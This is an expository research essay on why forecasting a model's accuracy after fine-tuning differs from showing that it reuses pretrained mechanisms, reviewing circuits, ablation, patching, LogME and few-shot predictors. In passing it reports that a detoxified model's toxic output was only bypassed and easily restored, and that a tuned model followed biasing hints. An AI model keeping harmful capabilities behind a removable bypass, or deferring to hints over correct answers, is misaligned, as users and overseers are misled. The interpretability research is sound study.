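# Why predicting fine-tuned accuracy differs from predicting reuse of pretrained mechanisms

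## What is predicted and what is reused

Developers usually build a machine-learning model in two stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network on a very large general dataset, such as web text for a language model or the ImageNet photograph collection for an image classifier. In fine-tuning, they train the same network further on a much smaller dataset for a particular task. The learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the network's weights, is also lower in fine-tuning, often by one to three orders of magnitude (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023, *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*).

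Fine-tuning takes time and computing power, and a developer may have dozens of pretrained models to choose from. Researchers have therefore proposed many predictors, which are quantities computed before fine-tuning to forecast its result. One is a transferability score, which is computed from a pretrained model's outputs or features on the target data and used to rank models or tasks. Another is few-shot accuracy, the share of questions a language model gets right when its prompt includes a few worked examples. Researchers test a predictor by comparing it with a criterion, the outcome they measure afterwards, which is usually accuracy after fine-tuning.

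The common explanation for why fine-tuning works is that the model reuses something it learned in pretraining. This explanation concerns computations inside the network, while accuracy concerns only its answers. A predictor could forecast those answers very well without showing whether the fine-tuned model still uses any pretrained computation to produce them.

### Mechanisms and circuits

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could track which object was in which box. Each problem placed seven objects in seven lettered boxes, such as an apple in Box F and a computer in Box Q, and ended with words like "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023, solved 66 percent of 500 problems, compared with 14 percent for guessing. Two versions of it fine-tuned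 on arithmetic expressions solved 82 percent, although arithmetic has no obvious connection to the task.

Llama-7B is a transformer, the standard design for language models, in which a stack of layers processes every word of the prompt. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one word's position to another's, and MLP blocks transform the information at each position. A mechanism is a computation inside a model that causes some behaviour, and a circuit is the set of components and connections found to carry it out. For the box task, Prakash and colleagues traced a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. The model finds the right object, such as the apple, mainly by its place in the list. The heads identify that place, carry it to the end of the prompt, and fetch the word that stands there.

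Different circuits can implement the same procedure. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained small networks that all ran the same procedure, which they call the algorithm, on very different numbers of neurons. A fine-tuned model might likewise carry out the pretrained model's procedure with newly trained components, so anyone claiming reuse has to specify which components are reused.

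### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means disabling a component to see how much performance depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe two common forms. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. They find mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Prakash and colleagues mean-ablated every attention head outside their box circuit, and the 72 remaining heads still solved 66 percent of the problems, the same share as the whole model. Random sets of the same size solved almost none. Removing any components reduces a network's capacity, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also use a random control. They compare ablating a circuit with ablating a random set of the same size and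 mix of component types. Their score is the extra loss in accuracy from ablating the circuit, divided by the intact model's accuracy. A small loss does not prove that an ablated head contributed little, because Heimersheim and Nanda note that some networks have backup heads, which are inactive until another head is disabled and then perform part of its function.

Activation patching means copying a component's activity from one run or model into another to test what that activity causes. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *PatchLens*. The experimenter runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and saves its internal activity. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". In a third run, the experimenter uses the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites the activity at one layer and one word with the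 saved activity from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activity was enough to change it. Copying from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and Mueller (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that the size of an effect includes interactions with other components, which can hide or inflate a component's importance.

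Patching also works between models. Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-7B and versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic on the same box problems, then copied the output of selected heads from the tuned models into the original. Patching only the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the tuned models. Fine-tuning had therefore improved the output of a step that the original model already performed.

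### Three claims behind one word

When people say that a fine-tuned model reuses its pretraining, they may be claiming any of three things.

The weakest claim is benefit, meaning that pretrained weights helped the model learn faster or become more accurate than the same network trained from scratch. Comparing two training runs is enough to establish this, without inspecting either network. A model can benefit even if no learned feature survives. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) describes gains that come from the scale of the pretrained weights, independent of the features they encode. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports a similar result for images cut into blocks and shuffled. Pretrained weights still sped up training on these images, even though shuffling destroys the shapes and keeps the low-level pixel statistics.

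Persistence is the claim that the old mechanism still exists after fine-tuning, whether or not it contributes to the new behaviour. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT2-medium, a small language model, to avoid toxic text. They found that its pretrained capabilities were "not removed, but rather bypassed", and a simple intervention brought the toxic output back. Jain and colleagues saw something similar in small models built for controlled tests. Some fine-tuned models appeared to have lost an ability, but a little further training on pretraining data revived it far too quickly for the models to have learned it from scratch.

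Dependence is the claim that the fine-tuned performance relies on the old mechanism and would fall without it. Repeatedly finding the same components in use is not enough to establish this. Li and Subramani measured how often the same components recur in a model's circuits across different examples of one task. For a Boolean logic task, the components recurred reliably, yet ablating them did little more damage than ablating a matched random set. They compared examples within a model, not a model before and after fine-tuning, but recurrence and causal importance need separate tests in both cases.

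From here on, a mechanism of the pretrained model counts as reused if it persists, meaning it does the same job in the fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuned performance depends on it. Benefit from pretraining is neither necessary nor sufficient for reuse. For example, reuse would bring no benefit if the model relied on an old mechanism that training from scratch would have produced just as quickly.

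The box task comes close to meeting the definition. When Prakash and colleagues ablated all but the original 72 heads in the three fine-tuned models they studied, the models retained 97, 89 and 88 percent of their accuracy. The old circuit had clearly persisted, and it was enough for most of the performance. Strictly, testing whether the models depend on it requires disabling the old circuit and leaving the rest intact, because other heads might be able to do the same job.

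### Routes to a given accuracy

A route is one of the internal ways fine-tuning can reach a given accuracy. Researchers have found evidence for at least six routes, and a single model can follow several at once.

Fine-tuning may keep or strengthen an old mechanism, as in the box task. Language models often abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports a more recent case, in which a pretrained Llama model began to follow such hints in chat format after fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained none. Patching eight attention heads reversed 54 to 73 percent of the changed answers, while patching random heads reversed at most 3 percent. Other tests indicated that the heads behind the behaviour were in place before any such tuning. This is good evidence that the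 tuned model used an old mechanism, although the result was a bias and not a gain in accuracy.

Fine-tuning may also connect old parts in new ways. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose arithmetic tasks on which the pretrained models did badly, so that fine-tuning had room to improve them. The components of the circuits stayed largely the same, but the connections between them changed at two to three times the rate of the components. The paper calls the result a new circuit. Rewiring old parts is hard to separate from another route, building a circuit that the pretrained model did not have, because how much has to change before a circuit counts as new is partly a matter of convention. Under the definition of reuse, the old mechanism must still do its old job, which a list of shared components cannot establish.

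Pretraining can also help in two ways that don't require the old mechanism to do the new work. First, it can provide well-scaled starting weights. In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Fredin Haslum and colleagues (2022) isolated this effect by drawing random weights with the same mean and variance, layer by layer, as those of a pretrained network. This keeps the scale but destroys every learned feature, so any advantage over ordinary random weights must come from scale. Second, the new task can use neurons that the old task hardly used. Sager and colleagues took a small network trained on addition with remainders and fine-tuned it on subtraction. It learned in 640 passes through the data, compared with 1,410 from scratch, but it lost much of that advantage when they removed such neurons before fine-tuning.

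Finally, fine-tuning may lead a model to retrieve stored answers. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a mathematics model whose test scores rose even when its training rewarded random or wrong answers. By patching activity between the original and the tuned model, they traced gains to solutions the model had memorised in pretraining. The tuned model was therefore reusing something from pretraining, but it was reusing memory, whereas a mathematics test is supposed to measure reasoning. Asking whether a model reuses its pretraining is thus incomplete without specifying which mechanism is meant.

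### The argument

The case for treating the prediction of accuracy and the prediction of reuse as separate problems rests on two premises and a conclusion.

1. Researchers select predictors for their agreement with accuracy after fine-tuning.
2. Fine-tuned models can reach the same accuracy by several routes, and only some of those routes are reuse.
3. Therefore a predictor's agreement with accuracy does not by itself show that it tracks reuse.

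Researchers conventionally measure transferability by accuracy on the new task. The survey *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines transferability as how effectively a new task can reuse knowledge from an old one, but quantifies it as expected accuracy on the new task. Benchmarks also use accuracy, and *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (2025) describes test accuracy after fine-tuning as the "ground truth score" for each model. A practical reason is that accuracy is easy to measure, whereas Matsoukas and colleagues note that it is difficult to measure directly whether a fine-tuned network reuses its features.

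The second premise is empirical. It would have been false if each task had only one internal solution, because accuracy would then also reveal the mechanism. The six routes show that fine-tuning can work in each of these ways, but because they come from different models and tasks, they do not show how often two models in the same comparison have equal accuracy while differing in reuse. The closest evidence comes from small networks trained from scratch. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) notes that such networks can solve the same arithmetic task with qualitatively different mechanisms.

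Many transferability scores bear on reuse by design, because they measure how well a pretrained model's existing features fit the new data. A high score is evidence that the model has usable features before fine-tuning begins, but it does not show that fine-tuning went on to use them. Even if the score matches the later accuracy, fine-tuning could have reached that accuracy in another way.

The conclusion leaves room for a predictor to track reuse by luck or by correlation. Matsoukas and colleagues found that, across their medical datasets, the gains from pretrained weights correlated strongly with their evidence for feature reuse. In such a setting a score that forecasts the gains may well forecast reuse too. How far one can lean on a correlation of this kind is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that researchers could express reuse as a number, for instance the share of accuracy lost when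 they ablate the old mechanism. Let *p* be the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between predictor and accuracy, and *q* the correlation between accuracy and reuse. The correlation between predictor and reuse must then lie between

*pq* − √((1 − *p*²)(1 − *q*²)) and *pq* + √((1 − *p*²)(1 − *q*²)).

Suppose a predictor's correlation with fine-tuned accuracy, *p*, is 0.8, which would make it a respectable predictor, and accuracy's correlation with reuse, *q*, is 0.5. The predictor's correlation with reuse could then be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92, so it might be an excellent guide to reuse or no guide at all. The two correlations guarantee a positive relation only when *p*² + *q*² exceeds 1, and calculating *q* requires measuring reuse.

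## Transferability scores for choosing an image model

Researchers have often measured how well predictors correlate with fine-tuned accuracy for image classifiers, where a transferability score can save a lot of time. In *LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021), fine-tuning one network to recognise types of aircraft took about 45 hours, including the search for good training settings. Computing the LogME score for the same network took 50 seconds.

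The standard way to validate such a score has three steps:

1. Run the labelled target images through each candidate network and compute its score.
2. Fine-tune every candidate on the target data and measure its accuracy on test images.
3. Calculate how closely the scores agree with the accuracies.

A good network fine-tuned at a bad learning rate can look worse than a poor network, so when Kaichao You and colleagues tested ten ImageNet networks on nine datasets, they tried 49 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for each network and dataset. They kept the combination that did best on validation images.

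### How LogME and other scores work

LogME stands for "logarithm of maximum evidence". It measures how well a linear model could predict the target labels from the features that the pretrained network already computes. For image *i*, the network's feature layer produces a vector *f*ᵢ of *D* numbers. Take one class, such as a type of aircraft, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the image belongs to it and 0 otherwise. The linear model is

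*y*ᵢ = *w*ᵀ*f*ᵢ + noise,

where *w* is a vector of weights. Before seeing any labels, the model treats each weight as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/α. The noise is also normal, with variance 1/β.

An obvious score would be the fit of the best *w*. With many features and few images, however, a linear model can fit the labels closely by chance. You and colleagues therefore average over all possible weights, which gives a quantity called the evidence:

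p(*y* | *F*, α, β) = ∫ p(*w* | α) p(*y* | *F*, *w*, β) d*w*.

Here *F* is the table of features for all *n* images. The integral has an exact solution. Writing *A* = α*I* + β*F*ᵀ*F* and *m* = β*A*⁻¹*F*ᵀ*y*, its logarithm is

L(α, β) = (*n*/2) log β + (*D*/2) log α − (*n*/2) log 2π − (β/2)‖*Fm* − *y*‖² − (α/2)‖*m*‖² − ½ log |*A*|.

The vector *m* holds the most probable weights given the labels. The ‖*Fm* − *y*‖² term penalises prediction errors, and the ‖*m*‖² term penalises large weights. The log |*A*| term, together with (*D*/2) log α, penalises features that give the linear model a lot of freedom to fit arbitrary labels. An algorithm adjusts α and β in turn until L reaches its maximum, usually within three rounds. LogME is that maximum divided by *n* and averaged over the classes, and a higher value predicts better accuracy.

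Everything in this calculation comes from the network before fine-tuning. You et al. note this and leave the features of the fine-tuned network to future work.

Other scores measure a similar fit in different ways. For an ImageNet network, LEEP (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) takes the probabilities the network assigns to ImageNet labels for each target image. It measures how well these predict the target label, given a table of which ImageNet labels tend to accompany which target labels. The H-score compares the variation between class averages with the total variation in the features, so it is high when the classes lie far apart and the features do not duplicate one another. The k-NN score is the accuracy of labelling held-out target images from the labels of their *k* nearest neighbours in the network's feature space.

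### Measuring agreement

Most studies compare scores with accuracies by Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which considers the models two at a time. A pair is concordant if the model with the higher score also has the higher accuracy, and discordant if it has the lower accuracy. Then

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs,

which runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose that four models have these accuracies and that two scores, X and Y, rate them as follows:

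| Model | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Score X | Score Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 3 | 4 |
| B | 88% | 4 | 3 |
| C | 85% | 2 | 1 |
| D | 80% | 1 | 2 |

Each score orders five of the six pairs correctly, so both have τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. But a developer using X would choose B, while one using Y would choose A, the best model.

Weighted τ corrects for this by giving more weight to pairs that include a top model. Models are ranked by accuracy, with the best at rank 0, and the pair at ranks *r* and *s* usually has weight 1/(*r* + 1) + 1/(*s* + 1). The pair A–B has weight 1.5, C–D has 0.58, and the six pairs total 6.25. Score X misorders A–B, so its weighted τ is (6.25 − 2 × 1.5)/6.25 = 0.52. Score Y misorders only C–D and reaches 0.81. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) favours these weights over logarithmic ones, which may add too little to ordinary τ, and quadratic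 ones, which give results too different from ordinary τ.

You et al. reported a weighted τ of around 0.5 for LogME on its worst dataset and 0.7 or 0.8 on most of the others. They use (τ + 1)/2 as the chance of ordering two models correctly, and so estimate that chance at 85 to 90 percent for LogME on most tasks. The formula is exact only for unweighted τ without ties. For example, Score X orders 83 percent of pairs correctly, but applying the formula to its weighted τ gives 76 percent.

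### How far the results depend on the comparison

Later studies found that much of this agreement depends on which models and datasets a benchmark includes. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* examined a widely used set of eleven ImageNet networks. Several are larger and smaller versions of the same design, and the larger ones usually rank higher. ResNet-152 came first on eight of ten datasets. A fixed ranking based on size and design, which ignored the target data, had an average weighted τ of 0.91 over six datasets, compared with 0.57 for LogME, the best of the six scores tested. When the researchers removed the large versions and kept seven networks, every score's weighted τ fell below 0.6 on all but two datasets. A score can do well on this benchmark largely by separating big networks from small ones.

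A wide spread in model quality has a similar effect. In *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition*, Singh, Li and Al Khalil (2025) fine-tuned 15 models to identify the stage of an operation from video frames. On one of their two datasets, LogME's weighted τ was 0.84. It fell to 0.24 when they removed the three best models, and to −0.07 when they also removed the three worst. The last figure is imprecise because only nine models remained, but LogME was clearly much better at telling strong models from weak ones than at ranking models of similar accuracy.

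*How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of such effects. It covers 715,000 variations of the validation experiment, which differ in the pool of models, the target dataset or the measure of agreement. About 297,000 concern semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image, and 418,000 concern image classification. The variations are far from independent, because they recombine the results of 272 pairings of model and dataset for segmentation and 171 for classification. But they show how easily a researcher could have reached a different conclusion from the same fine-tuned models.

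For each variation, Agostinelli and colleagues ranked five transferability scores from best to worst. They then calculated how well the rankings agreed when one part of the experiment changed, with 1 meaning the same ranking every time and 0 meaning no agreement. Changing the target dataset lowered agreement the most, to 0.23 for segmentation and 0.62 for classification. Changing the pool of models lowered it the least, to 0.60 and 0.80. LogME was the best score in 56 percent of the segmentation experiments. N-LEEP, a variant of LEEP that replaces the old labels with clusters of features, was best in 73 percent of the classification experiments but only 4 percent of the segmentation experiments, the fewest of all five scores.

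Researchers sometimes validate scores the other way round, by fixing one network and predicting its accuracy on different tasks. Nguyen and colleagues created 200 tasks by drawing between 2 and 100 classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. LEEP's Pearson correlation with accuracy after fine-tuning was at least 0.94. But tasks with more classes tend to be harder, and Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2021), in *Newer is not always better*, showed that LEEP also tends to fall as the number of classes rises. Agostinelli and colleagues checked how much this matters by using the number of classes as a score. Its weighted τ averaged 0.87 over four datasets, nearly the same as LEEP's 0.88. When every task had the same number of classes, LEEP's average dropped to 0.42.

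### Accuracy, gain and noisy rankings

A network may be accurate on an easy task without having benefited from pretraining. Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, therefore tested scores against two outcomes. One was accuracy after fine-tuning. The other was the relative gain from pretraining,

(accuracy from pretrained weights − accuracy from random weights) / accuracy from pretrained weights.

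To predict the gain, they computed each score for a pretrained and a randomly initialised network, then applied the same formula to the scores. They ran over 42,000 experiments on 16 datasets with 23 existing measures. Some were transferability scores, and others measured the distance between the pretraining and target data.

Methods that predicted either fine-tuned accuracy or the gain from pretraining often failed to predict the other. Across eleven network designs on CIFAR-100, N-LEEP had a weighted τ of 0.82 with accuracy and −0.53 with gain, while the k-NN score had 0.84 and 0.43. The k-NN score was the only method whose correlation stayed positive throughout the experiments, although for some datasets it was barely above zero. Gain is a better guide than accuracy to whether pretraining helped, but it measures the benefit of pretraining rather than the reuse of pretrained mechanisms.

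Transferability scores can be unreliable even for ranking models by fine-tuned accuracy, particularly when data are scarce. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (Claßen, Sourget and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scores on eight medical datasets. All the candidate models were ResNet-18s that differed only in their pretraining data, so differences in network size could not help the scores predict accuracy. The scores' rankings agreed poorly with the fine-tuned rankings on every dataset.

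Part of the problem was that the scores were unstable. When Claßen and colleagues drew different random samples containing 5 percent of a breast-ultrasound dataset, LogME ranked a network pretrained on blood cells first for some samples and last for another. The fine-tuned rankings also changed with the performance measure. A network pretrained on colon tissue came second on breast ultrasound by accuracy but eleventh by AUROC, which measures how well a model separates the classes and is less affected by unequal class sizes. The test set had only 156 images, and this network tied with three others for second place, four correct answers behind the top network, so no score can be expected to predict an order that depends on so few images.

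### Other ways of fine-tuning

In the studies so far, fine-tuning usually meant updating all of a network's weights. *Feature Space Perturbation* (Khoba, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also tested updating only the last block of layers and the final classification layer. With this partial fine-tuning, the average weighted τ over five scores and eleven datasets fell from 0.59 to 0.47. The scores depend only on the pretrained network and the target data, so they stayed the same, and τ fell because the ranking of the fine-tuned models changed.

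LogME's results don't fit one possible explanation, that scores based on pretrained features work best when fine-tuning preserves those features. Khoba and colleagues' third method trained only the final layer, so every fine-tuned model still relied on its pretrained features. LogME should have done especially well here, because its linear model closely resembles the layer being trained, but its average weighted τ was 0.28, compared with 0.54 when all the weights could change. N-LEEP's average rose slightly, from 0.57 when all the weights could change to 0.62 when only the final layer was trained.

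Nguyen and colleagues found a different pattern with LEEP. For nine ImageNet networks, it predicted accuracy well when they retrained only the final layer, but neither LEEP nor the rival measures did so when they fine-tuned the whole network. They suggest that accuracy after full fine-tuning depends on a network's design and size, which these measures ignore. They add that training a whole network to convergence could in principle make its accuracy independent of the original task. The two studies give no reason to treat a score's high correlation with accuracy as a sign that fine-tuning has preserved the pretrained features.

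### From accuracy to reuse

Test accuracy, AUROC and the gain over random weights are all calculated from models' outputs, without examining the fine-tuned model's internals. The earlier bound on what a score's success can imply about reuse follows from a short geometric argument.

Suppose that every model in a pool has a score, an accuracy and a measured amount of reuse. Take each of these three lists of numbers, subtract its average and rescale it to length one. The results are three vectors, *s* for score, *a* for accuracy and *r* for reuse, and the Pearson correlation between any two lists is the dot product of their vectors. As before, let *p* be the correlation between score and accuracy and *q* the correlation between accuracy and reuse. Now split *s* and *r* into a part that lies along *a* and a part perpendicular to it:

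*s* = *p* *a* + √(1 − *p*²) *u*

*r* = *q* *a* + √(1 − *q*²) *v*

Here *u* and *v* have length one and are perpendicular to *a*. Multiplying the two lines gives the correlation between score and reuse:

*s*·*r* = *pq* + √((1 − *p*²)(1 − *q*²)) (*u*·*v*).

The term *u*·*v* is the partial correlation between score and reuse, which is what remains of their correlation after removing what accuracy explains. Neither *p* nor *q* constrains it, so it can take any value from −1 to 1, and these extremes give the ends of the bound.

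For positive *p* and *q*, squaring both terms shows that *pq* exceeds the square root only when *p*² + *q*² > 1, which is the condition given earlier for a guaranteed positive correlation. If *p* is 0.8, *q* must exceed 0.6. In the surgical-video study, LogME's Pearson correlation with accuracy across all 15 models was 0.65, so *q* would have to exceed 0.76 to guarantee that LogME correlates positively with reuse.

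The bound also holds for Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. For Kendall's τ, which most of these studies use, counting pairs gives a simpler bound. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.8 between score and accuracy means that they order 10 percent of pairs differently, and a τ of 0.5 between accuracy and reuse means that they order 25 percent differently. Score and reuse must then order 15 to 35 percent of pairs differently, so their τ is between 0.3 and 0.7. This range is narrower than the −0.12 to 0.92 found earlier for Pearson, partly because a given value of τ indicates closer agreement than the same value of Pearson's correlation. In normally distributed data, a τ of 0.5 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.7.

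If a score's τ with accuracy and accuracy's τ with reuse are both positive, the score's τ with reuse is guaranteed to be positive only if the first two add up to more than 1. The same rule applies to weighted τ, provided that the accuracy ranking sets the weights in every comparison, and to averages over several datasets. LogME's weighted τ with accuracy averages 0.57 on the eleven-network benchmark, so accuracy and reuse would need an average weighted τ above 0.43 to guarantee a positive average between LogME and reuse.

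None of the studies that validated these scores measured reuse, so nobody knows whether their models meet that condition. A researcher also can't use a value of *q* from another set of models, because the calculation requires all three quantities for the same pool. In the surgical-video study, removing just three of the 15 models from the pool cut LogME's weighted τ from 0.84 to 0.24.

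## Few-shot accuracy as a predictor for language models

A language model can attempt a new task before anyone fine-tunes it, so developers can use its few-shot accuracy as a more direct predictor than a score computed from its features. To measure few-shot accuracy, they put a few worked examples, called demonstrations, before a new question and let the model continue the text. If the task is to sort film reviews, each demonstration might be a review followed by "positive" or "negative". The model's weights don't change, so it has to infer the task from the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. A prompt without demonstrations is called zero-shot.

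Perplexity is cheaper still, and developers track it throughout pretraining. It measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. If the model gives the probability p(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁) to each word of a text of *N* words, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log p(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words, so lower is better. As models get larger, their perplexity generally falls and their accuracy after fine-tuning rises. But developers often have to choose between models of the same size, where the relationship between the two is much less certain.

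### Fifty versions of one model

*Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) tested both predictors on models of equal size. The models were 50 variants of one model with 1 billion parameters, each made by continuing its pretraining on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The variants differed in learning rate, in their mix of web pages, code and other text, and in their training objective. Some learned to predict the next word, some to fill in hidden stretches of text, and others to do a mixture of the two.

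The researchers then fine-tuned every variant on three types of task: commonsense reasoning (five datasets), retrieval (four), and closed-book question answering (two). Retrieval prompts include a document that may contain the answer, while closed-book questions have to be answered from memory. The 50 models form 1,225 pairs, and the table gives the percentage of pairs for which each predictor correctly identified the model that did better after fine-tuning. Guessing would get 50%.

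| Predictor | Commonsense | Retrieval | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 33 | 38 | 35 |
| Perplexity on hidden stretches of text | 70 | 62 | 61 |
| Few-shot accuracy, commonsense | 57 | 57 | 53 |
| Few-shot accuracy, retrieval | 70 | 77 | 70 |
| Few-shot accuracy, closed-book | 44 | 45 | 47 |

Ordinary perplexity predicted worse than chance. Few-shot retrieval accuracy was the best single predictor overall, ordering 77 percent of model pairs correctly (a Kendall's τ of 0.53). Few-shot closed-book accuracy ordered fewer than half of the pairs correctly, even for closed-book fine-tuning. That result could be due to chance, because two unrelated rankings of 50 models agree on half of the pairs on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, but it gives no sign that few-shot closed-book accuracy is a useful predictor.

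Two of the variants show how few-shot accuracy can fail to predict fine-tuned accuracy. Both learned to predict the next word, and web pages made up 76 percent of the extra training data for each. The rest was code for one and Wikipedia for the other. With five demonstrations, the code variant scored 1.2 out of 100 on closed-book questions and the Wikipedia variant scored 20.3. After fine-tuning, they scored 37.7 and 37.6. A third variant, trained on the same mix of web pages and code but with a different objective, scored 20.0 with demonstrations, so training on that mix doesn't necessarily erase the facts. The first code variant probably still had them but failed to produce them when prompted.

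Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier, built from decision trees, to combine all five predictors. For each predictor, it received both models' values, their difference and their product. They trained it on pairs drawn from 30 of the variants, tested it on pairs from the other 20, and repeated this with 20 random splits. It was right in 75 percent of pairs for commonsense, 73 percent for retrieval and 75 percent for closed-book questions. On the same splits, few-shot retrieval accuracy alone was right in 69, 72 and 68 percent of pairs.

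The classifier's remaining error of about 25 percent was concentrated among models that scored similarly after fine-tuning. It was near chance on the fifth of pairs with the smallest differences and about 90 percent accurate on the fifth with the largest. The fine-tuned retrieval scores of all 50 variants ranged only from 46.6 to 49.0, so chance variation in training may explain some of the ranking. The classifier was more useful for making a shortlist, since the best model was always among its top eight.

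### What the forecast may be tracking

The scores Zeng and colleagues published for each variant suggest that learning rate helps explain why better perplexity tended to go with worse results after fine-tuning. Thirty-five of the variants were trained on the same data, one for each combination of seven training objectives and five learning rates. For every objective, the highest learning rate gave worse perplexity than the lowest but better results after fine-tuning in all three task families.

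Few-shot retrieval accuracy also rose with the learning rate for every objective, which accounts for much of its success as a predictor. Among these 35 variants, 105 pairs share a learning rate and differ only in objective. Few-shot retrieval accuracy orders 73 of those pairs correctly for fine-tuned retrieval, but only 62 for closed-book questions and 55 for commonsense, counting a few ties as misses. Outside retrieval, then, it mostly separated high learning rates from low ones, much as some transferability scores separate big image networks from small ones.

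A second reason to doubt that the forecast reflects reuse is that retrieval is the only family best predicted by its own few-shot accuracy. If the forecast worked because fine-tuning reuses whatever the model does with a few-shot prompt, the same should be true of every family. The test is rough for commonsense, where 45 of the 50 few-shot scores lie within three points of one another, so noise could hide a real relationship.

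Nobody has measured reuse in these 50 models. By the same pair counting as for Kendall's τ, few-shot retrieval accuracy is guaranteed to order most pairs of models correctly by reuse only if fine-tuned retrieval accuracy orders more than 73 percent of them correctly by reuse.

### How a model uses demonstrations

Researchers know a good deal about what happens inside a model when it reads a few-shot prompt. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts that label sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" after a pleasant sentence and "bar" after an unpleasant one. Pretraining can't have taught the model this code, so it has to come from the demonstrations. In Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, the circuit works roughly as follows:

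1. About 20 attention heads in the middle layers carry the class of each sentence, pleasant or unpleasant, to the position of the label that follows it. That position then holds both the label and the class that goes with it.
2. Heads in the early layers detect whether any label has appeared twice. If one has, this signal switches on the later copying step.
3. Two heads represent the class of the new sentence at the end of the prompt.
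4. About 90 heads in the upper layers compare that class with the stored ones and copy the labels that match. About two dozen others push against the most recent label, which the model would otherwise favour.

Gao and Gao tested these steps by patching activity between prompts that differed in one sentence or label, and by mean-ablating heads. Ablating 20 of the copying heads roughly halved the odds of the correct label against the wrong one, while ablating 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Two other models from different developers used the same overall procedure with different heads.

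Other tasks need somewhat different circuits. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) studied five tasks in Gemma-2 2B, such as giving a country's capital or the past tense of a verb. The researchers first kept only the connections that process each demonstration separately and combine the results at the end. The model retained at least 85 percent of its accuracy on three tasks but less than 60 percent on the other two. Restoring some connections between demonstrations raised this to at least 90 percent on every task when the prompt contained ten demonstrations.

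In many tasks, the outputs of a few attention heads at the end of the prompt add up to a function vector, a compact summary of the task. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Bakalova et al., 2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers add the vector from a few-shot prompt to the model's activity on a zero-shot prompt and measure whether the model now performs the task. The paper cites earlier studies in which it did. The heads that produce the vector were also largely part of the circuits that Bakalova and colleagues traced.

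Equal few-shot accuracy can also come from different mechanisms. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small networks to continue sequences generated by random processes. Networks trained on few processes learned to recognise which process had produced a sequence and recall its stored probabilities, while those trained on many estimated the probabilities from the sequence itself. Both methods can work well on sequences from processes used in training, so accuracy on those sequences would not show which method a network used.

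### When the demonstrations are gone

Developers usually test a fine-tuned model without demonstrations. In Gao and Gao's task, the heads that store and copy labels would then have no demonstration labels to process. The two heads that represent the class of the new sentence could still function, and fine-tuning could train other weights to turn that class into a label. A fine-tuned model may therefore share the task features of the few-shot circuit but not the whole circuit.

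Retrieval questions are a partial exception. The document stays in the prompt after fine-tuning, so heads that copy an answer from it could continue to do so. This could help explain why few-shot retrieval accuracy remains a fair predictor of fine-tuned retrieval at a fixed learning rate, but only a study of the circuits could confirm it.

Removing the demonstrations can change the mechanism even when the weights stay the same. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared function vectors from demonstrations with those from written instructions for the same tasks, and found that the heads producing the two sets overlapped only partly.

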